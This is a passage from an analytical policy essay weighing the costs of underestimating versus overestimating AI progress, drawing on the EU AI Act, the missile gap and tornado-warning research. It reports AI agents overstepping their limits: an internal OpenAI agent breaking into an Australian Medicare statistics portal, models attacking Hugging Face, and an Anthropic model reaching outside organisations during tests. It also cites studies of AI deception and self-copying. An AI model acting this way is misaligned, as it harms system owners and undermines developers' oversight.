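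Legislators had chosen the August date two years earlier. If they had expected such agents by the spring of 2026, they would have had a reason to choose an earlier date, though the gain might have been small. Four months after the AI Office received its powers, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

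### Authorities without staff, access or powers

Extra warning time is of little use to an authority that cannot respond. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than governments' ability to measure or govern them. According to the panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand the changes and adapt their rules. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also warns that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it, which is a bleaker account of the evidence dilemma than the one in the international assessment.

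Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Bengio also led the international assessment, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

A government that underestimates AI progress may hire too few testers, and having too few testers can also cause it to underestimate progress. Without testers, it can't see how capable the newest models are, so its estimate stays low and the treasury has no reason to pay for testers. An analyst therefore can't assume that a staff shortage began with a bad forecast.

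Australia's experience in 2026 shows how hard the causes are to separate. In June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

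| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |

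The prime minister complained about how long OpenAI took to report the breach, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Most of the delay was OpenAI's, since 83 of the 92 days passed before it told anyone in the government. The company found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, then took another four weeks to send an email to an address for security tip-offs from the public. The government accounted for the other nine days. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but nobody told it about the breach until the end of those nine days.

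A higher estimate of AI progress might have shortened the first 83 days. A government that expected AI agents to break into public systems in 2026 could have required developers to report such events promptly. Australia's government is now considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. A reporting duty would have applied most clearly to the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. But the EU already had such a duty, and OpenAI did not comply with it after the RubyGems incident, so a reporting law would also have needed enforcement.

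The flaw in the portal is harder to blame on a poor forecast of AI progress, because a human attacker might have found it too. It let any visitor who found it make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Ordinary security work may explain why the same agent had just failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which presumably worked with the same official expectations about AI. Ignorance of AI was not the obvious reason for the delay in September either. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, yet Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice an email about its own system. The direct harm was probably limited, as OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

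The breach also illustrates how people who maintain software can fall behind AI systems. An AI system found the flaw 88 days before the portal's owner confirmed it. If AI systems find flaws faster than people can fix them, a low forecast can leave a team understaffed. Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a month and receives 80 reports a month. A planner who expects 20% growth sees no need to hire, because the team can still handle 96. If the number doubles to 160 instead, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year. The team would then take more than seven months to get to a new report.

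In this invented example, an underestimate does no harm until it exceeds the team's spare capacity, and then the harm builds up every month. A better forecast would help only if the team's funder acted on it early enough to recruit and train people. If the budget was fixed anyway, a lack of funding caused the backlog, and the analyst should not attribute it to the estimate.

### Rules written for slower progress

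Legislators may need years to revise a law based on a forecast that an agency can revise in a day. A mandate, definition or exemption written for slow progress can therefore stay in force long after everyone has abandoned the forecast. Changing it takes new legislation, and those who benefit from the old rule have a reason to resist. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before the AI Office could enforce the rules for the most powerful models. Over that period, a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles nine times. An amendment that took half as long would still need more than 30 months, slightly longer than the regulator in the earlier example.

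The dispute over the companies' internal tests concerns the Act's exemption for "research, testing and development" of AI models that nobody has placed on the market or put into service (MLex, 2026). The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so its drafters did consider experiments outside the laboratory, but they seem not to have considered a model that leaves a closed test through its own actions. OpenAI's models did this when they attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

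The Commission has two arguments for applying the Act anyway. It told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally.

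Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover models that escape. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks the problem lies in the design of the whole law. The Act regulates products, so its main concepts were designed for products that companies have released, and experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

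People also disagree about what those powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest tool. Soares reports that since August the office has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also says the office can restrict or recall dangerous models on the market. He wants the Commission to give the office more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

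Whether an underestimate is to blame for the slow response depends on who is right about the law. If the Commission is right, the Act already covers these tests, and the delay comes from a shortage of staff or will, or from caution in a first case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office first reviewed documents the two companies had volunteered, and sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. More accurate forecasts would not have fixed a shortage of staff or political support.

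If the critics are right, the drafters assumed that a model does little harm before its release, which left a gap in the law. Had they expected more harm, they could have closed the gap by adding a sentence about models that escape from tests. They may have had other reasons for a broad exemption, such as protecting research from rules meant for products, but that aim did not require them to exempt a model that attacks someone else's computers. Of the 2026 cases, this is the one where acting on a higher estimate would have had the smallest downside.

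The exemption may also be easier to change than the theory of fixed institutions suggests. Lawmakers have already reformed the Act, and the Commission could narrow the exemption by reinterpreting it, although companies could challenge that in court. It is too early to say how hard the beneficiaries would fight an amendment. But the Commission is one source of inertia. When journalists asked about a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

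### How much evidence to demand

A government can believe that AI is progressing quickly and still wait for proof of harm before it acts. The result may look the same as if it had underestimated progress, but the fault lies in its rule for deciding when to act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments systematically neglect some risks when they set a high bar for evidence. One of its examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in 2024 and said that regulation had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

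They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice can survive the training that removes such statements. New kinds of harm have no record until the first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Officials who demand strong evidence in every case will therefore, in effect, treat missing evidence as a low probability of harm, acting on visible, familiar harms and passing over others that may be just as large.

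*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Its overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

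Researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. A regulator that requires the same standard of proof for all risks might then never act on the risk from these properties, however serious it was. The review's evidence was also old when it was published, because the systems it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues recommend adjusting the standard of proof to the type of risk and investing in better tests, and they warn against both short-term alarm and dismissal.

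Casper and colleagues also argue that in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, industries used calls for more research to delay regulation until long after it was needed. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against the California bill and invite readers to guess which is which.

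One objection to these precedents is that they were picked with hindsight. We now know that tobacco and fossil fuels did great harm, but few people remember the debates over feared technologies that turned out to be safe, where those who asked for more evidence were right. To find out how often demands for more evidence are a mistake, a historian would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. If only one warning in ten proved justified, two famous examples would be weak evidence about the rest. Even then, the threshold rule for warnings would favour acting if a miss did more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so the objection weakens the precedents without showing that waiting is better.

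Tobacco is also an awkward comparison because the doctor who testified in 1965 was disputing evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. For the gravest AI risks, much of the evidence does not exist yet. Neither objection undermines the argument about biased evidence, because it doesn't depend on the precedents. A standard that requires observed harm will miss any harm that has not happened yet, even if most past warnings were false.

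Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may build or sell. But they see it as a reason to hurry with rules that produce information, such as a duty to report incidents. These rules burden developers less and would give governments a better basis for their next estimate.

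## What overestimating AI progress costs

A government that prepares for AI systems that come late, or never, still gets some use from its spending. Suppose it opens a testing centre that costs 20 million a year because it expects dangerous systems in 2028, and they arrive in 2030. If 60% of the centre's work is useful for existing systems, the two-year error wastes 16 million of the 40 million spent. In the quantile rule, the cost of overestimating by one year is therefore the annual expense multiplied by the share that has no other use. That share is small for engineers who can test any model and large for equipment with a single purpose. Besides these direct costs, a failed forecast may damage the forecaster's credibility.

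### Money, staff and attention

Critics of AI forecasts often complain that work on speculative dangers takes resources away from harms that already exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, for example, that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

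The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that present harms get more research attention than catastrophic risks. It estimated that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment (AI systems that act against their developers' intent, with disastrous results) by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also put the number of alignment researchers across all companies at about 125, compared with more than 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness at Microsoft alone. The figure of 125 is rough because it comes from a 2022 projection, and a count of papers cannot show what the right split would be. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that fear of future systems had deprived research on present harms of resources by 2025. They don't cover government budgets, where the complaint might be stronger.

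Buyers can also waste money by overestimating what a system does today. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Forecasters who were too optimistic about self-driving cars and radiology in the 2010s likewise mistook good results in favourable conditions for evidence that the technology was ready. Narayanan and Kapoor cite New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law, as a case of a government adopting AI too quickly.

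A treasury can make this kind of mistake more expensive by spending the savings from AI before they exist. Suppose a finance ministry expects AI to save a health department 5% of its 10 billion budget from next year, and cuts the budget by 500 million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. If the savings start three years late, the department is short by 1.5 billion and has to cut services or ask for the money back. If it has already dismissed staff, it must also recruit replacements. The ministry's error was about adoption, so a perfect forecast of AI capability would not have helped.

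Losses in actual cases are harder to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor call many uses of AI by the US Department of Government Efficiency dubious, but they give no figures for savings that failed to appear. They also see harm in moving too slowly, because people who can't get help with tax or welfare rules from a government service already ask commercial chatbots, which are less accountable for their answers.

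### Rules that come too early

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, they take 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million and 0.02% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 billion. The protection may be worth that price if the danger is real. Otherwise, the small firm spends the money for no benefit, and the large firm may lose a competitor, which Sarma and colleagues count among the harms of excessive precaution. Legislators can reduce this harm with exemptions, and the AI Futures Project points out that most attempts to regulate AI safety have included some for open-source projects.

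Limits on what models may do can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Google has added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which finds software flaws by feeding programs unexpected input. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose this help while determined attackers trained their own models. Their argument assumes that defenders can fix the flaws they find, since a team that already has a backlog gains little from a tool that finds more.

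Early rules may also fix categories that stop making sense. A law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although the same insurer may use it both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions discourages firms from trying new kinds of human oversight in between. But both problems come from misjudging how people will use AI, which lawmakers could do just as easily while expecting too little of it. The EU's exemption for research and testing may turn out to be an example.

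*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives a clearer example of a rule that looked worse with time. In the 1990s, the US government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

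Officials seem to have made this mistake because they gave too little weight to the reasons people other than criminals had for wanting encryption, and probably not because they overestimated the technology. Encryption did become powerful and widespread, and criminals did use it. The episode is therefore evidence that restrictions can do harm, but not that high forecasts lead to restrictions.

Legislatures sometimes narrow overly broad bills before passing them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about emergency powers and executive orders, which skip the legislative process that narrowed that bill.

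### If AI turns out to be ordinary

*AI as Normal Technology* allows for very large effects from AI, since Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal". But they expect those effects to take decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had reorganised their buildings and workforce around it.

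Someone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive soon has reason to favor nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. To do this, governments could license developers, restrict chip exports and ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If superintelligence arrives, officials then have only a few developers to watch.

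If AI progresses more slowly than expected, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, restricting who can develop it makes society less safe. With fewer developers, many products depend on the same model, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies can study the most advanced systems closely. Governments that rely on the restrictions neglect other defences and are unprepared when a model leaks or training becomes cheap. Power also becomes more concentrated, which worsens the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from an ordinary technology, such as inequality and mass surveillance.

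They admit that the reverse is also true. Open models would help society adapt to ordinary AI but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, so no compromise removes the conflict. They would start with measures that help in either case, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. They would also promote open models, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

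Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparing expected costs as a way to settle the matter. They say estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. If so, there is no usable probability to put into the threshold rule for warnings.

The AI Futures Project thinks this refusal is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero, and they contrast it with nuclear war. But forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for, since it rested on unproven assumptions about how the coronavirus would spread. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares,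 such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded, and asks only that officials not treat uncertainty as safety. This seems right, because a government that declines to name a probability still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing treats the probability as below its threshold for acting.

The two sides also disagree about adoption. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures can be true if many people use AI a little. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and on AI systems that begin to improve themselves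 within two to ten years, so it does not require the whole economy to move quickly.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project addresses the harm from drastic measures mostly by denying that anyone is proposing the worst ones. It does not want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and says that few safety groups, if any, do. It prefers rules for large companies and treaties between states. It also supports many of the measures on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, and counts the two authors as "75% allies". Overestimating AI progress would do little harm if it led to those shared measures. The argument also has little bearing on laws about misinformation or deepfakes, as a review in the law journal Jotwell notes, because lawmakers can see those harms without a forecast.

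Events in 2026 exposed a weakness in the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that most of the risk came from deployment, and they expected organisations to demand proof of reliability before giving AI systems important work. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal had not been deployed to work on either system. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that slow adoption delays AI's economic effects, but that attackers don't have to wait for adoption.

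Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose nonproliferation, partly because rivals can match the most advanced models within months. Each restriction would delay rivals only briefly, so governments would need ever stricter ones, perhaps including approval for every new model. Even a few months might be enough to repair the most important software, though not for a regulator that needs 30 months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders such a head start.

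Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in accepting rapid progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), an essay announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years without reform. They criticise people who would leave such obstacles in place, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

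This position makes the case against drastic measures depend less on a low forecast of AI capability. The three remain doubtful about self-improving AI because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. Those rejections are directly relevant to the AI Futures Project's forecast, but early failures are weak evidence about systems a few years away.

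Institutions' slow adoption of AI is less reassuring about harm than about jobs. A hospital may need years to adopt a system that an attacker can use the same day, and it may be just as slow to improve its defences. An official who concludes from slow adoption that there is plenty of time could be wrong about security even if they are right about the economy.

### The missile gap

Overestimates of a rival can be more expensive, because the rival may respond to the preparations. The best-documented example began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was building such missiles much faster than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of CIA histories and documents, reproduces the projections US intelligence agencies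 approved in February 1960, along with the numbers analysts established later.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint projection for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, and earlier guesses had been worse. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles by 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had its first operational missile in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer missiles than the Soviets.

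The analysts were right that the Soviet missile worked. But it was unwieldy and needed enormous launch facilities, and Moscow had decided to deploy very few. The analysts did not know this, and they took continued testing as a sign that deployment would follow. They noticed that testing was slower than expected. An expert panel had predicted 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959 but by August had counted 15. The agencies stopped describing the Soviet effort as a crash programme but still projected hundreds of missiles.

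They also could not find the launch sites. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of about 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the known test range. The Air Force replied that the search was missing the evidence. American spy planes had photographed too little of the country to refute this, so the argument continued until satellites had photographed enough of it in 1961.

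Some of those who made or used the estimates had an interest in high numbers. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, gave the highest figures. In a later estimate, it expected about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap against the Eisenhower administration. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. But self-interest can't fully explain the error, since even the Army and Navy figure was twelve times too high.

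Part of the missile gap came from comparing different kinds of figures. The Arms Control Association explains that until January 1960, the published figures for Soviet missiles described what the Soviet Union could build, and people compared them with what the United States planned to build. What a country could build is near the top of the range of likely outcomes, while what it plans to build is closer to the middle, so this method would have shown a gap even between two identical programmes.

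The cost of the overestimate is less certain. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at the same time. But those successes, a missile test and Sputnik, were real and would have caused alarm even if the projections had been accurate. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. The agency had an obvious reason to prefer that account, though the order of events supports it. Some of the money went to science education and student aid, which were useful even without a missile gap.

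Estimates of Chinese or American AI could go wrong in similar ways. The strongest systems may be secret, and companies that want contracts or lighter regulation benefit when officials believe a rival is ahead. A successful test may again be weak evidence of deployment. If analysts in either country compare the most the other country could achieve with what their own companies plan, they will find a gap even if none exists.

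Anyone can test a model that a rival has released, so analysts could refute a false claim about it in days. Kapoor and Narayanan put publicly available systems at most a few months behind the most advanced. Secret systems are harder to check. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the model inside can do, so analysts have no equivalent of the launcher count.

The comparison fails most clearly because AI methods spread quickly, whereas American missiles did not give the Soviet Union missiles. A government that speeds up its own AI research may soon speed up its rival's, and the original overestimate could then come true. Sarma and colleagues describe a peaceful version of this in the chip industry, where companies treated Moore's Law as a schedule they had to keep. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An overestimate could also start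 a conflict, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might sabotage the rival's data centres.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other into unsafe adoption, because accidents mostly hurt the country that was careless. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they leave out military AI. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces are central to any arms race and that the US military depends on civilian AI companies. The missile gap supports this objection, because fear of an opponent's weapons drove that race.

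### Innovations that nobody pursued

When a licence is too expensive for a company to start, there is no record of what was lost. The founders may not know what they would have invented, and potential customers don't know what they missed. The harm is easier to document when an AI agent breaks into a government portal, because investigators can find the date, the flaw and the people affected.

The loss can be large even when nobody notices it in any one year. Suppose a new medical use of AI would produce benefits that rise steadily over ten years to 10 billion a year and then stay there. A rule that delays its start by one year costs about 1 billion a year for a decade, or 10 billion in total, before discounting. Patients in the tenth year would see benefits of 9 billion and have no reason to think anything was missing. This calculation depends on knowing the final benefit, which nobody knows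 for a product that hasn't been invented. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost to restrictions on AI.

Comparing places or periods with different rules helps only a little in judging how early regulation affects innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that clear US rules for small drones in 2016 encouraged their use, and point to a rapid rise in registered drones. But requiring owners to register drones increases registrations even if nobody flies more. The example does suggest that regulation can encourage innovation, so an analyst can't assume that every early rule suppresses it.

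Some of the harm may be impossible to quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they see no way to measure the harm of violating that principle. The AI Futures Project doubts that laws against bias in AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would pass the same test.

Because these losses are invisible, an agency may leave them out of its cost ratio, which amounts to setting them at zero. Opponents of a rule can instead claim that it blocked innovations of any size, since nobody can check. The benefits of preparation are often just as hard to see, because a prevented disaster leaves no record either.

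## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

An overestimate can keep doing harm after its predicted date has passed. If an agency warns that dangerous AI systems will arrive by 2028 and none do, officials may ignore its next warning, which could be correct. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. If the effect is strong, the harm from a false alarm goes beyond the preparations it prompted, and an agency has a reason to warn less readily. Researchers have tested for the effect mostly in situations involving tornadoes, icy roads and small sums of money. For AI, the evidence consists of some surveys about blame and a long public dispute over the scenario *AI 2027*.

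### Lies, unlikely events and overconfidence

The boy in the fable lied about seeing wolves, so the villagers had good reason to stop believing him. People now use "crying wolf" for almost anyone who raised an alarm about something that turned out fine, including honest forecasters. One forecaster might give a 5% chance to a disaster that, as is usual with such odds, doesn't happen. Another might think a disaster is nearly certain and be wrong because they know less than they believe.

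A record of false alarms can expose overconfidence, but how quickly it does so depends on the probabilities the forecaster stated. If a forecaster gives each of two independent events a 90% chance and neither happens, the forecaster was either very unlucky or wrong, since accurate probabilities would produce that result only 1% of the time. If such events each have a 50% chance, the probability that five in a row fail to happen is about 3%. If each has a 5% chance, the probability that twenty in a row fail to happen is 36%, and it takes 59 for that probability to drop below 5%. Giving up on a forecaster after one false alarm is therefore hasty if the warning was of a 5% chance, and much less so if it was of a 90% chance. If the forecaster gave no probability, the audience can't tell whether giving up is hasty.

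Forecasters can make themselves nearly impossible to refute by assigning a small probability to every conceivable disaster. Warnings about AI are also seldom independent. A general slowdown in progress would make many of them fail together, and an audience should not count those failures as separate mistakes.

### Tornado warnings

Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while it is in force. Because the false alarm rate varies across the country, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) could use a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether places with more false alarms had more deaths and injuries per tornado. Where the rate was one standard deviation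 higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held across several definitions of the areas and time intervals.

Simmons and Sutter also found that longer warning times saved lives, and that this effect was about as large as that of false alarms. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. If they are right, the cry-wolf effect can cancel the whole benefit of warning more readily, even when missing a tornado is far worse than taking shelter unnecessarily.

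However, casualties are indirect evidence, because the regression has no data on whether individual people heard a warning and ignored it. Some places may have many false alarms and many deaths for a shared reason, such as storms that are hard to forecast.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers called within a month of a tornado or tornado warning in the county and asked people what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimates imply that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

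Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate the frequency from 1 (never) to 10, almost two thirds answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. Once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, people's ratings had no significant relation to the official rate or to what they did in the storm. People who trusted their local forecasters gave lower ratings. So false alarms seem to have changed behaviour without changing how common people thought they were. Perhaps people learn from experience in ways they can't report. But with only 17 counties, the official rate took at most 17 values, and almost any other difference between the counties could have produced the same pattern. The response rate was only 11%, and nearly a third of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' population. Trainor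 and colleagues urge caution about the result.

The larger study by Lim and colleagues, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in four rounds, found no such effect. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had issued predicted whether people took protective action. Residents again thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, but so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. This may be because people who pay close attention to the weather notice more of the warnings' successes and failures, and also act more often.

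It isn't surprising that residents misjudge the rate, because the weather service doesn't announce when a warning turns out to be false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters lied. About 7% meant a siren test or a faulty siren. So a tornado that dissolves ten minutes before reaching a town might lower some residents' trust but not others'.

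### Icy roads and a game with tokens

Participants in laboratory studies see every false alarm, usually within seconds. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated nights. They received a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. They saw a forecast low and advice from a decision aid, which sometimes recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the frequency of these false alarms between groups.

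Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Very low rates probably hurt decisions because an aid can avoid nearly all false alarms only by failing to warn of many nights that do freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore moderate.

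Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, tested the form of the warning more directly. In their experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game for money. In each round, a player could pay a fixed number of tokens for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50%. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the players, whose best choice without further information was to take the risk. Some players saw the exact probability for each round. Others saw only a flat recommendation, based on that probability, to pay or to take the risk. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

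| When protection cost 75 tokens | No forecast | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players took the risk when that was best | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Players paid for protection when that was best | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |

Flat advice worked slightly better than showing the probability when it matched players' usual choice. When players usually skipped protection, those given flat advice to pay for it did so only 62% of the time, while those who saw the probability paid in 88% of equivalent rounds. The same pattern appeared when protection cost 25 tokens and players usually paid. Players given flat advice to skip protection did so 68% of the time, compared with 94% for those who saw the probability.

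Bolton and Katok attribute the gap to the cry-wolf effect. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow advice to depart from the usual choice, by about 5% for players who could see the probability and about 9% for players who had only the recommendation. Wrong forecasts did not make players less willing to follow advice to stick with the usual choice, presumably because players who stopped trusting the forecast went back to that choice anyway. If this carries over to governments, whose usual choice about a new danger is to do nothing, wrong forecasts would weaken warnings about AI but not reassurances.

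The experiment is less clearly about false alarms than its title suggests, because Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast, including misses, where a loss occurred after the forecast had favoured taking the risk. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the study's benchmarks imply, about nine in ten wrong forecasts in the 75-token game were misses, so the errors seen by players who ignored warnings in that game were mostly failures to warn. An agency that underestimates AI progress may therefore lose credibility too, and people could become less likely to heed its later warnings. Trainor and colleagues cite work that also modelled both false alarms and missed tornadoes as influences on trust in the weather service.

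In a follow-up with 118 students at another university, Bolton and Katok told some players how they had derived the recommendation. They found little sign that this helped the players, who needed to see the number itself.

### Why the findings differ

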